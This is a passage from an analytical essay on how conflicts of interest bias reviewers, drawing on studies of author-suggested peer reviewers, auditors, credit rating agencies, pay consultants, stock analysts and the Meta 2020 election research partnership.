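Still, some reviewers may well have made the right criticisms but stopped short of recommending rejection. Wager and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know an author may be reluctant to reject a paper even after writing an objective and critical report. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) offers a small piece of evidence for this from an atmospheric science journal. On 24 papers, a suggested reviewer and an editor's reviewer gave identical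 ratings for significance, scientific quality and presentation. They made the same final recommendation on 21 of these papers. The suggested reviewer's recommendation was more favorable on the other three, which are too few to rule out chance.

In the study by Wager and colleagues, the gap disappeared after authors responded to the comments, when 65 suggested reviewers and 66 of the editors' reviewers favoured acceptance. The editors' reviewers had moved further towards acceptance, perhaps because authors worked hardest to satisfy the reviewers who leaned towards rejection. If so, the harsh first reviews improved the papers, and authors with only friendly reviewers might have revised their papers less.

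This evidence is fairly reassuring about the director asking friends for comments on a draft. But her donors receive only the verdict, which is the part of the review that friendship is most likely to distort.

### Why nominated reviewers are kinder

Some of the gap could arise because strong papers get more of their suggested reviewers. Comparing both kinds of reviewer on the same paper removes this explanation. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison using data on 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. Each step between recommendations, such as from major to minor revision, counted as one point. Suggested reviewers were 0.36 points more favorable across all papers and 0.22 points more favorable on papers that had both kinds of reviewer. So up to about 40% of the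 overall gap may come from which papers the suggested reviewers read, though papers with both kinds of reviewer may also be unusual in other ways.

Bornmann and Daniel examined 135 papers that each had one reviewer suggested by the authors and one who was not. The suggested reviewer made the more favorable recommendation on 22% of the papers and the less favorable one on 11%, and the two agreed on the rest. In a separate analysis of 552 papers, Bornmann and Daniel used later citations as a rough measure of quality. Among equally cited papers, the odds of a worse rating were 30% to 42% lower when the authors had suggested the reviewer.

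Comparing an author-suggested reviewer with an editor-chosen one on the same paper cannot show why they disagree. The suggested reviewer may be a friend, may share the authors' assumptions, or may understand the work better. Schroter and colleagues think better understanding is a more plausible explanation than friendship, because authors recommend experts in their own field who will see why the paper matters, while an editor's choice may be less interested or even want it rejected. The Swiss and Australian funders both thought bias was the more likely explanation.

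Some of the evidence doesn't fit well with the explanation that nominated reviewers understand the work better. If they did, they should write better reports, but studies that hid the source of each review from the raters found no such advantage. At PLOS ONE, editors rated suggested reviewers' reports slightly lower, though they knew who had suggested each reviewer. Nominated reviewers' scores should also track quality at least as well as other reviewers' scores, but in Australia and Britain they agreed unusually poorly with the rest. Planting errors in the work, as the board might do in the director's agenda, would test the explanation more directly, since reviewers who understood the work better would find more of them.

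Reviewers' dependence on the authors seems to explain less of the gap than selection does. The British council has the largest gap, even though it never tells applicants who reviewed their proposals (an applicant who nominated only two people could often guess). The suggested reviewers in the study by Wager and colleagues probably did not know that the authors had suggested them, so few can have been returning the favour, but shared assumptions could still have influenced their reviews.

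Evidence on whether anonymity helps is mixed. Schroter and colleagues found a much larger gap at the BMJ, where authors learn who reviewed them, than at journals that hide reviewers' names. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the BMJ differs from the other journals in many ways. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared two similar journals, one with open and one with anonymous review, and found that suggested reviewers were kinder at both.

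Bornmann and Daniel argue that only random assignment of papers to the two kinds of reviewer could prove bias. None of these studies assigned papers randomly. Wager and colleagues describe an older experiment at a surgery journal that came closer to removing authors' motive to choose friendly reviewers, because the journal told authors that their nominees' reports would not affect the decision. The nominees were still less critical, but only slightly, as one would expect if authors choose friendlier reviewers when the reports affect the decision. However, one journal with its own scoring scheme is weak evidence for this.

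### Reviewers whom authors exclude

Many journals also let authors name people who should not review their paper. At PLOS ONE, authors did so for 24% of papers, and editors nearly always respected their wishes, inviting an excluded reviewer for only 78 of these 1,902 papers.

Acuna and colleagues could compare excluded and editor-chosen reviewers on only 42 papers. The excluded reviewers were harsher by 0.80 points, more than three times the gap between suggested and editor-chosen reviewers. Authors seem good at predicting who will dislike their work. If these few papers are typical, a director might gain more from vetoing one hostile reviewer than from nominating one friend.

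But a reviewer may be harsh because she has found a real flaw or because she is a rival, and these scores do not show which. Editors may also have had special reasons to overrule the authors in such rare cases. The Swiss foundation dropped nominations but still lets applicants exclude people who may have a conflict of interest. That seems reasonable for a funder with thousands of possible reviewers, but it would be riskier in a field with only ten.

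### Whether editors and panels correct for the bias

A lenient review does less damage if someone who knows how the reviewer was chosen weighs it against other reviews. Some editors appear to do this. At two of the three journals that Kowalczuk and colleagues studied, editors' decisions followed the other reviewers more closely than the suggested ones, but this was not the case at the third.

Schroter and colleagues found 106 papers on which the two kinds of reviewer disagreed. Editors rejected 69 of these papers, so they usually sided with the harsher reviewer. They sided with the suggested reviewers on 54, which looks like indifference to who picked the reviewer. Journals reject many papers anyway, so siding with the harsher reviewer may not have been a deliberate policy, but it limits what an author can gain from one friendly reviewer.

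The British panels made no such correction. Jerrim and de Vries found that proposals with the same set of grades were equally likely to be funded whether or not one grade came from a nominated reviewer. When independent reviewers gave the same average grade, a proposal had about a 20% chance of funding with no nominated reviewer and about a 40% chance with a top grade from one. A grade of "good" or lower, which 15% of nominated reviewers gave, cut the chance by about two-thirds. Panels may have reasoned, as in Calvert's model, that a friendly reviewer's doubts are especially worrying. But they also gave nominated reviewers' praise more weight than seems justified, given how weakly it was connected with other reviewers' grades.

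PLOS ONE accepted 67% of papers when the editor had chosen all the reviewers, 79% when the authors had suggested some of them, and 89% when the authors had suggested all of them. Differences between the papers may account for part of the gap.

The director's arrangement is closest to the 89% case, but it has no editor, and she may be the only person who reads the reports. Bornmann and Daniel advise editors who use a suggested reviewer to add more than one reviewer of their own choosing. Donors could ask to do the same, but their reviewers would need access to the eighty pages, which only the director can grant.

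## Auditors, credit raters and pay consultants: what the records show

Scientists mostly review papers and grants for no pay, but auditors, credit raters and pay consultants earn fees from the organisations they judge. Disclosure rules have let researchers compare those fees with the verdicts. If money alone captured reviewers, all three groups should be more lenient with the clients that pay them most. Credit raters were in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but the evidence that auditors and pay consultants are is much weaker.

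### Enron and Arthur Andersen

A company pays an auditor to check its accounts each year and publish an opinion on whether they are fair. In the US, a committee of outside directors chooses the auditor, and many companies then ask shareholders to ratify the choice. The audit firm may also sell the company other services, such as tax advice. Managers have a large say in who gets that work, so a strict audit could cost the firm more than the audit fee. Some shareholders worry about this, and FIU Business reports research by Kannan Raghunandan that linked votes against auditors in 2003 to the share of the auditors' fees that came from other work.

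In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's fees included $5.7 million for advice on partnerships that Enron used to make its accounts look better, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), which covered an investigation by a committee of Enron's board. A group of these partnerships, the Raptors, were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but their main asset was a claim on Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. In October 2001, Enron closed the Raptors and took a charge of about $710 million. Andersen also decided that accounting it had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules, and the correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron was bankrupt by December.

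Andersen had seen at least some of the danger. Enron's directors told US Senate investigators that nobody had informed them of Andersen's repeated concerns about the Raptors. A reviewer who complains only to the managers does little for the people who rely on the review. Likewise, one of the director's three reviewers could phone her about the 31 misses but leave them out of the written review. She would hear honest criticism, but her donors would get the kind of review a captured reviewer would write.

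The committee concluded that Andersen had probably failed in its professional duties. An Andersen partner replied that the investigation was "nothing more than a self-review" by a board trying to shift the blame. The criticism of the board was fair, but Andersen had also been checking accounting it had advised on.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The Enron case alone was weak evidence for the ban, because audit firms had also sold consulting to thousands of companies whose accounts were sound.

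### Looking for an effect of fees

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's public warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dread these opinions because they can frighten lenders, so captured auditors should issue fewer of them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between these opinions and the fees auditors earned from other services, from audits, or in total.

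In *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct accounts they had already published, which suggests that the auditor missed or accepted an error. They compared what these companies and similar ones that made no corrections paid their auditors between 1995 and 2000. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit work, two services Congress had just banned auditors from selling to their audit clients, had no significant positive link with corrections. Fees for unspecified other services had some link, while companies that paid their auditors more for tax services made fewer corrections.

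The simplest explanation is that auditors have too much to lose. DeFond and colleagues think the costs of a lawsuit and a damaged reputation outweigh the extra fees. This adds legal risk to DeAngelo's argument about auditors with many clients. The record of smaller audit firms, which have fewer other clients to lose, fits this explanation. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, smaller firms that depended more on a client's fees let that client report profits that its business explained less well. After the act raised these firms' legal risk, the link between fee dependence and such profits disappeared.

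But *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that the measures may also be too crude to detect softening, and that any harm may affect only a small subset of companies. An invented example shows how easily a study could miss such harm. Suppose 1,000 companies are in financial trouble, and half of them buy a lot of consulting from their auditors. Auditors issue warnings to 20% of the companies that buy little. Among the others, pressure from managers suppresses one warning in ten, so only 18% receive one. A study of these companies would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. To find one four times in five, it would need about 6,000 companies in each group.

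Evidence from Norway makes both explanations less convincing. Auditors of private companies there face little risk of a lawsuit, yet researchers found no sign that auditors who earned high fees issued fewer going-concern warnings. Their tests used between 17,000 and 433,000 yearly records. Something other than lawsuits, such as professional norms, may therefore keep many auditors honest. But even a large sample can't reveal softening that doesn't change whether an auditor issues a warning. In the experiments on hired experts, the employer had a clearer effect on which evidence they stressed than on their ratings.

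### Long tenure and compulsory rotation

Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a company. They found no increase after long tenure, even though an auditor who has worked with the same managers for fifteen years may trust them too much. New auditors may miss more because they know less about the business, or companies already in trouble may be more likely to change auditors.

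A law that forces companies to change auditors on a fixed date makes the second explanation less likely. Italy has had such a law since 1975, with a nine-year limit for listed companies. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged about 16% less. Even so, audited profits were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. The European Union nevertheless made rotation compulsory from 2016, usually after ten years. The US audit regulator considered a similar rule in 2011 and later dropped it.

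Rotating reviewers would probably burden a closed research group more than rotating auditors burdens an Italian manufacturer. Each new reviewer has to learn an unfamiliar agenda from unpublished documents, and each departing one leaves knowing the group's secrets. The audit evidence gives the director little reason to replace a knowledgeable critic only because he has served for years, but it is less informative about a critic who was her friend from the start.

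### Ratings that departed from the model

Researchers studying credit ratings had a record, which audit research lacks, of what the reviewer's own method had recommended before anyone adjusted it. The ratings were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices. The owners of the top slice get paid first, so it can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the loans are mediocre. Rating agencies used computer models to calculate how large the AAA slice could safely be, and the banks that assembled the CDOs wanted it as large as possible.

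Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it gave 916 CDOs. Most of the detail is in an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009). The agency made the AAA slice larger than its model implied in 84% of cases, and on average the adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO's value to the slice. The adjustment was largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices according to the model, the agency raised the slice from 43% of the CDO to 69%. In the fifth with the largest, where the model implied 85%, it added almost nothing.

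An agency may have good reasons to overrule its model, since analysts can know things that the model leaves out. But the managers' experience, insurance and extra collateral did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with large adjustments were later downgraded more severely than the others. If the analysts had been using better information, those CDOs should have held up as well as the rest.

The draft also reports that only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued before April 2007 met the agency's own default-risk limit for that rating. Most met only the limit for AA, the next rating down. If the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the slices would have been rated BBB on average. Griffin and Tang estimate the difference in value at $86 billion.

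The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, examined over two million of the rating agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. The pattern appeared when researchers compared an agency's ratings with rules it had written beforehand. Donors could ask the director's reviewers to write down in advance how many misses would make a detector's failure critical. A reviewer who later called 31 misses out of 40 "moderate" would be contradicting his own rule, but only someone with access to the appendix could notice.

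Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, came closer to isolating the incentive. They compared two departments of the same agency and found that the one rating new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one monitoring the same CDOs afterwards. Changes in the underlying loans, long gaps between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. About 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed a key test under the monitoring department's methods. CDOs for which the rating department had made more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

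Both departments had to protect the agency's reputation, but only one also had to win the next deal. The agency in effect had its own back-check, which it seems to have ignored.

### Favours for the best clients

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially for very complex deals and during the credit boom. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between issuers, so the result does not merely show that the biggest issuers sold better products. In a working paper on the same European deals, Hau and Efing found the effect especially strong for products with the worst collateral. These findings match the model by Bolton and colleagues, in which agencies inflate ratings most in boom times and for large or repeat clients.

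*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's did worse than those with a single rating. If issuers had only been shopping for the more lenient agency, the slices with a single rating should have done worse. The two agencies often disagreed about the quality of the loans and how likely the loans were to fail together, yet they typically arrived at AAA slices of the same size. Competition seems to have led each agency to adjust its result. Issuers may also have shopped for ratings, since Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of it in 2009.

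The director's donors should ask whether her reviewers knew each other's verdicts before writing their own. Reviewers who reach the same conclusion also don't confirm each other's work if their assumptions are incompatible.

Credit ratings also provide evidence on consulting. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Baghai and Becker in India, where regulators began requiring rating agencies in 2010 to disclose their other business with the companies they rate. Agencies rated companies that bought other services from them higher than rival agencies did. These companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect favorable information that the agencies had learned about their clients.

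Most audit studies looked for a similar effect and did not find it. One reason may be that ratings are easier to test, since several agencies often rate the same bond and some of the bonds default. Another may be that US rating agencies long had less to fear from the courts than auditors did, because courts often treated ratings as protected opinions, though Standard & Poor's did pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings. A confidential review of a research agenda seems closer to rating a complicated CDO than to auditing a factory, because it requires a lot of judgement, there are few possible clients, and reviewers have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

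### Advice on the boss's pay

A company's board often hires a consulting firm to recommend how much to pay the chief executive. Many of these firms also sell the company other services, such as managing its pension plan, and the chief executive ultimately controls that spending. A firm that recommends modest pay could lose the larger contract for those other services.

*Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants* (2007), a US House committee staff report, made notorious the conflict of consultants who advise a company on executive pay while selling it other services. Conyon (2011) summarises the report's main figures in *Executive Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*. At least 113 of the 250 largest US companies used such consultants, who earned on average about $2.3 million for other services and less than $220,000 for pay advice. In 30 cases, the company had told its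 shareholders that the consultant was independent. Where the conflict was largest, the median chief executive's salary was 67% higher than at companies without conflicted consultants.

Large companies pay their chief executives more and probably also buy more pension advice, so that last comparison proves little. In a letter to the SEC, Carter (2009) described a study with Brian Cadman and Stephen Hillegeist, published in 2010 as *The Incentives of Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, which took size, industry and performance into account. It covered 755 companies and used three signs of a conflict:

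- The company disclosed that its pay consultant also sold it other services.
- The consultant was not one of two large specialists that sold only advice on executive pay.
- The company bought a lot of other services from its auditor, which suggests that it tolerated conflicts.

None of these signs was consistently associated with higher pay, or with pay that depended less on performance. But the first sign, disclosure of other services, was a poor measure of conflict. Only 22% of the companies disclosed such services, and the House staff had found that over two-thirds of large companies with conflicted consultants did not disclose the conflict. If the same was true of these 755 companies, more than half of those that Carter and her co-authors counted as free of conflict had one. A conflict that raised pay by 10% would then appear to raise it by only about 4%. The comparison with the specialists'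 clients largely avoids this problem, and it showed no effect either.

Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, studied 1,341 US and 124 Canadian companies. Chief executives earned more where the pay consultant also sold the company other services, and in Canada they earned more where the fees for those services were large relative to the fees for pay advice. But when Murphy and Sandino compared US companies whose consultants sold other services with closely matched companies whose consultants did not, the difference in pay was no longer statistically significant. Conyon notes that their statistical model was poor at predicting which companies hired a consultant, so the matched comparison is inconclusive.

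Part of the disagreement concerns which companies hire consultants. *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* covered 2,110 companies and found that weakly governed ones paid their chief executives more and were also more likely to use consultants. Among companies matched on both governance and economic characteristics, those with consultants did not pay significantly more. A lenient consultant may therefore be a symptom of a weak board. A later paper, *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (Murphy and Sandino, 2020), attributes part of the higher pay to conflicts of interest but most of it to the more complicated pay plans that consultants introduce.

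### The 2009 disclosure rule

In 2009, the SEC began requiring companies to disclose their pay consultants' fees for other work. According to a memo by the consultancy FW Cook (2009), the rule applied only if the other work cost at least $120,000 a year, and it exempted a consultant working for management if the board had a different one.

Many companies then switched to specialists that sold only pay advice. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Compensation consultants lead to higher CEO pay* (2014) summarises an early version of a study by Chu, Faasse and Rau, which followed more than 1,000 US companies from 2006 to 2012. Companies that switched to specialists paid their chief executives about 10% more than those that kept their old consultants. If the old consultants' other services had been the problem, pay at the companies that switched should have fallen relative to pay elsewhere. Pay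 rose by 13% at companies where management hired an additional consultant that dealt only with pay.

In the summary, consultants are a "justification device" for high pay. Chu, Faasse and Rau are more cautious in the published version, *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?* (2018). They argue that the rule separated companies that had probably used consultants to overpay from those that had used them to set pay properly, and that some specialists serve shareholders badly while some consulting firms with other business serve them well. Companies chose whether to switch, so those that did may have been planning to raise pay anyway.

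Even so, the rule seems to have made some consultants look more independent without making them stricter. The same would happen if the director replaced her old office-mate with a stranger who shares her views.

### Consultants hired by boards and by managers

Murphy and Sandino found that US chief executives earned more when the consultant worked for the board rather than for management, and the result held after matching. This runs against reformers' usual argument for having the board hire the consultant, which is that a consultant hired by management works for the people whose pay is at issue. In his British data, Conyon found no significant difference in pay according to whether the board's pay committee had appointed the consultant.

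A board may want the consultant to justify a decision it has already made. Ruth Bender's interviews at twelve British companies, which Conyon also reviews, suggest that consultants lend legitimacy to the decisions of pay committees. Boards that plan to pay executives generously may also take more care to hire an adviser who looks independent, which would produce the American result even if the advice had no effect. The same could happen if the director's board chose her reviewers after publicly praising the agenda.

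Chacon, Gordon and Yore (2025), in *Compensation Consultants*, found that boards tend to dismiss consultants whose pay recommendations are far off, especially when they are too high. Pay falls after the change, and the directors then get more votes from shareholders. This discipline is weaker when the chief executive is powerful or poorly monitored. In Britain, by contrast, Goh and Gupta found that executives got larger salary increases in the year their company switched consultants. This suggests shopping for a favourable opinion, though total pay showed little such effect.

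Consultants may still favor higher executive pay to win repeat business. After 2009, among consulting firms that sold several services, higher chief executive pay was associated with higher fees for pay advice, but not with fees for other work. This is consistent with consultants wanting to be rehired, but complicated pay plans could also raise both the consultant's fee and the chief executive's pay. A ban on side contracts would not remove the incentive to be rehired.

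### Standards, lawsuits, inspections and signatures

Auditors work under constraints that confidential reviewers of research mostly lack, so the reassuring audit studies are weak evidence of how those reviewers would behave. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that US auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, whose terms have precise technical meanings. A second auditor can therefore judge whether the first did enough work. The director's reviewers have no comparable standard that requires them to read every appendix or defines when a detector's misses are serious enough to report.

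Investors who lose money can sue an auditor, but the director's donors have no contract with her reviewers and may not know their names. A regulator also inspects audit firms, including small ones every three years. *The Impact of Non-audit Services on Going Concern Opinions Revisited* describes how the regulator's reports on these firms can be clean or deficient, whereas nobody inspects a research reviewer's notes. An auditor's opinion is public, so anyone can compare it with a later bankruptcy, but the director decides who sees her reviewers' opinions.

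Pay consultants also lack most of these constraints. In *Who Really Determines CEO Salary Packages?* (Romanek, 2016), Susanna Gallani of Harvard Business School asks whether they should meet accountability standards similar to those for auditors.

Andersen worked under written standards, signed public opinions and could be sued, and it still approved Enron's accounts. No independent regulator inspected its work then; Sarbanes-Oxley created one in response. But once Enron's losses became public, clients left Andersen and the firm collapsed within a year. If the director's detector failed three years from now, her donors might never learn that a reviewer had read about the 31 misses and left them out.

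## Critics who depend on access: analysts and academics using company data

Stock analysts and academics often earn no fee from the companies they judge, but many of them depend on those companies for information.

This dependence can distort criticism because critics may soften their work to keep their access, and companies may shut out harsh critics. Whoever controls the information also decides which questions outsiders can answer, which limits even critics who aren't afraid of losing access. In the director's case, a reviewer could leave out the 31 misses so that he can use the group's models next year. The director could drop a reviewer who reported the misses, or remove the appendix from the eighty pages so that nobody could report them.

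### Optimism in exchange for information

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and recommend which shares to buy or sell. Managers know more about the next quarter than outsiders do, and they may tell more to analysts who speak well of them. Lim (2001) argues in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* that even an analyst who only wants to be accurate may therefore do best to make forecasts that are too optimistic.

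Suppose an analyst who gets no help from managers makes unbiased forecasts with a typical error of 10 cents a share. If she adds 3 cents to every forecast, managers talk to her, and their information cuts her random error to 8 cents. Her total error is then √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 cents, so the biased forecasts are more accurate. The same is true of any bias below 6 cents. Investors who know about the bias can subtract the 3 cents and reduce the error to 8 cents.

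Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with the model. But investors can measure an analyst's usual bias only because companies regularly report their actual earnings. The director's donors have no such record for her reviewers, so they couldn't subtract the bias even if flattery had gotten the reviewers better information.

Ke and Yu (2006) studied which analysts gained from pleasing managers in the 1990s and earlier, when companies could still tip off favoured analysts. Managers like high forecasts early on and forecasts they can beat at the end. An analyst might predict earnings of $1.10 a share, then cut that to $0.98 just before the announcement so the company could beat the forecast by reporting $1.00. Analysts whose forecasts went from too high to too low were more accurate overall and less likely to lose their jobs.

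According to the abstract of Ke and Yu's *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, both advantages were greater at companies with heavy insider selling and at those with hard-to-predict earnings. This makes sense if the analysts were trading flattery for information, since insiders who are selling gain most from a pleasant surprise, and a manager's hints are most useful when earnings are hard to predict. The results also held whether or not the brokerage had investment banking business, so a wish to win banking fees probably doesn't explain them. But better accuracy is only indirect evidence of access, since skilled analysts may have been good both at forecasting and at guessing what managers wanted.

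### After the ban on selective disclosure

In 2000, the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD). As Business Insider explains, it requires companies that disclose important non-public information to release it to everyone in the market at the same time.

Managers could still choose which analysts questioned them on earnings calls, where executives discuss the latest results and then take questions. *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts of calls held after the ban and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question. Analysts who had downgraded the company tended to lose access. Everyone on a call hears the answer, but the analyst who asked the question benefits most, because she can choose one that fills a gap in what she already knows.

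Enthusiastic analysts may also try harder to ask questions, and a transcript doesn't show who was still waiting when the call ended. *Playing Favorites* describes a call where it seems more likely that the company chose who took part. In April 2007, 11 analysts covered Sealed Air, but the company let only a few take part, all with favourable recommendations. They joked with the chief executive and asked hardly any difficult questions. A listener who didn't know about the other analysts might have concluded that nobody had serious doubts.

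Some analysts who get more access also know more. *Ties That Bind* found that analysts who had once worked at the same place as a company's executives were more likely to speak on its calls. They also made more accurate forecasts and more informative buy and sell recommendations. A reviewer who once shared an office with the director may have a similar advantage over a stranger.

Private access probably survived the ban to some extent. Basu and Xiang (2020), in *Why Don't Analysts Always Value Earnings Conference Calls?*, found that forecasts did not become more accurate around the calls, and suggest that some analysts already had private information. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) describe access to management as one of the most valued services in the business. This evidence shows that access stayed valuable and that managers kept rationing it, but not how much softening the ban prevented.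 A closed group could not copy the ban without giving up its secrets, but the director could at least give all her reviewers the same files.

### Access and the next job

Analysts who are on good terms with managers may also find it easier to get work. *It's Showtime* (2015) followed analysts whose brokerage firms had closed. Those who had usually been among the first to speak on earnings calls found new jobs faster. Other brokerages seemed to value both their skill and their connections to management, but investment firms, which hire analysts to guide their own trades, did not seem to value connections to a particular company's management.

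The early speakers also showed more strategic distortion between their recommendations and their forecasts. An analyst can please managers with a glowing recommendation while keeping her earnings forecast realistic, since the next results will soon show whether the forecast was wrong. A reviewer could similarly report all 31 misses and still call the agenda promising.

In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had covered. In their final year as analysts, their forecasts, target prices and recommendations shifted in ways that suggest they were trying to win their future employer's favour. Some of the shift may have been sincere, since an analyst who comes to admire a company might both praise it and want to work there. But investors reading the reports could not have known that the analyst might soon join the company.

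### Economists who need company data

Economists readily accept that regulators gradually come to favour an industry because they need its information. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014), a finance professor, argues that the same applies to economists who need proprietary data. Tenure and a duty to publish should make academics harder to capture than analysts, but he doubts that these are enough. A private dataset can make a researcher's career, and companies give data to people with a reputation for treating their sources well. Researchers who expect a company to block an embarrassing result will also avoid topics that might produce one.

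In one of the examples, a payday-loan company offered a younger colleague the chance to run a field study because she had written a paper with a very positive view of such loans. The company had no say over her conclusions, but it had to approve the study, and an embarrassing result would have put further work with any payday lender in doubt. Even if she were completely honest, the published research would still favour the industry, because the company had invited her and not a critic.

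Louis Wells, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote a teaching case from public sources about Enron's troubles in India. Enron was upset, and somebody from the school's administration asked whether anything could be done. A colleague was writing a case on the same subject with Enron's cooperation, so Enron had to approve it before release. Wells eventually withdrew his case and taught a shortened version of the colleague's, which he said was richer in information and still met his teaching goals. That may be true, but students no longer had the case that Enron had not approved.

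Zingales tested for capture using 144 of the most downloaded papers on executive pay. Papers that defended the level of pay got about 78 more citations than other papers with the same number of downloads. About 8% of the papers with no business-school author defended it, compared with 19% of those with at least one. Major economics journals also seemed to prefer papers that defended the level of pay, but only three of the 144 had appeared in those journals, and two of the three defended it.

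These results provide little support for the argument about data. US companies have to publish what they pay their top executives, so researchers can do much of this work without a company's permission. Zingales also classified the abstracts himself, and he knew the hypothesis. Business schools may also attract people who already think that executives deserve their pay. Zingales replies that industry benefits whether it selects its friends or influences them. That is true, but selection and dependence need different remedies.

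Two of the proposed remedies address the data problem more directly by requiring researchers to disclose their agreement with the company and how many related studies they conducted but did not publish. As with reviewer shopping, readers can correct for missing results if they know how many there were.

That count would miss studies that never started. ProMarket's *Uber and the Sherlock Holmes Principle* contrasts two studies. Two academics wrote the first with past and current Uber employees, using the company's data. The second, by Barrios and co-authors, examined whether ride-hailing had increased fatal accidents. Uber and Lyft did not share data for the second study, although the researchers would have done the work for free.

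### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

A closely watched attempt to protect academics who depend on a company's data began in August 2020, when Facebook (now Meta) announced a study of its effects on that year's US election. Fortune (2018) had already reported that the company looked for research projects that fitted its business goals, and that some academics did paid consulting work for it that they never published.

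Under the new terms in Facebook (2020), seventeen outside academics would work with the company's own researchers. They would register their hypotheses and methods before starting, so that nobody could later hide an unwelcome result. The company could read papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but could not reject them. It funded the research and paid the Facebook users who took part, but the academics took no money. Joshua Tucker, who led them with Talia Stroud, told Fortune (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence."

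Stroud and Tucker, rather than Facebook, chose the other 15 team members, mostly from Social Science One, an initiative that builds partnerships between companies and academics. But the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* notes that the initiative's founders had recommended Stroud and Tucker to the company. The team included longtime critics of Facebook, so its members were not chosen simply for being friendly to the company.

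The company also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to watch the project and publish an assessment. He too was a hand-picked reviewer, but he had unusually good access and freedom to publish. He observed more than 500 hours of meetings, did 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviewers' reports.

### Independence by permission

In 2023, Wagner concluded in *Science* that the studies from the Meta 2020 US election research partnership were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained that the academics had the final say on the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests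 on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. The academics could, for example, switch off a user's account or change the order of posts, but they could not test a new design that might reduce polarisation.

The academics also never held the raw data on individual users, because getting it would have required them to become temporary employees of Meta, and they refused in order to stay independent. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Their strict rule about money therefore left them more dependent on Meta's staff to handle the data. It also meant they had to find their own funds for research assistants and publicity, which Wagner thinks many researchers in other countries could not do.

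Meta had legitimate reasons for caution. The Financial Times' *Investigating Facebook* (2021) reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users without proper consent, and that Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle a government privacy case. But when a company refuses access on privacy grounds, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether privacy is the real reason, just as it is hard to tell why a line in a review was redacted.

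One team wanted data on who followed whom, but Meta did not provide it. After Science had accepted the paper, an academic said they regretted not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used network data. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher mentioned that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information, so the academics had to know what to ask for.

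Meta's staff also influenced which results came out first. They recommended starting with the experiments that changed what users saw, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, presented the papers as further evidence that there was little sign of harm. Both Science and Wagner rejected that interpretation.

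Critical results have come out since. An NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study* paper from April 2025 reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election felt slightly better than those who left for only one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Meta evidently did not suppress this, though readers had by then had almost two years to absorb the first headlines. According to the updated version of Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, journals had published six of the project's papers by May 2025, while Wagner had spoken of 17.

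### The temporary algorithm changes

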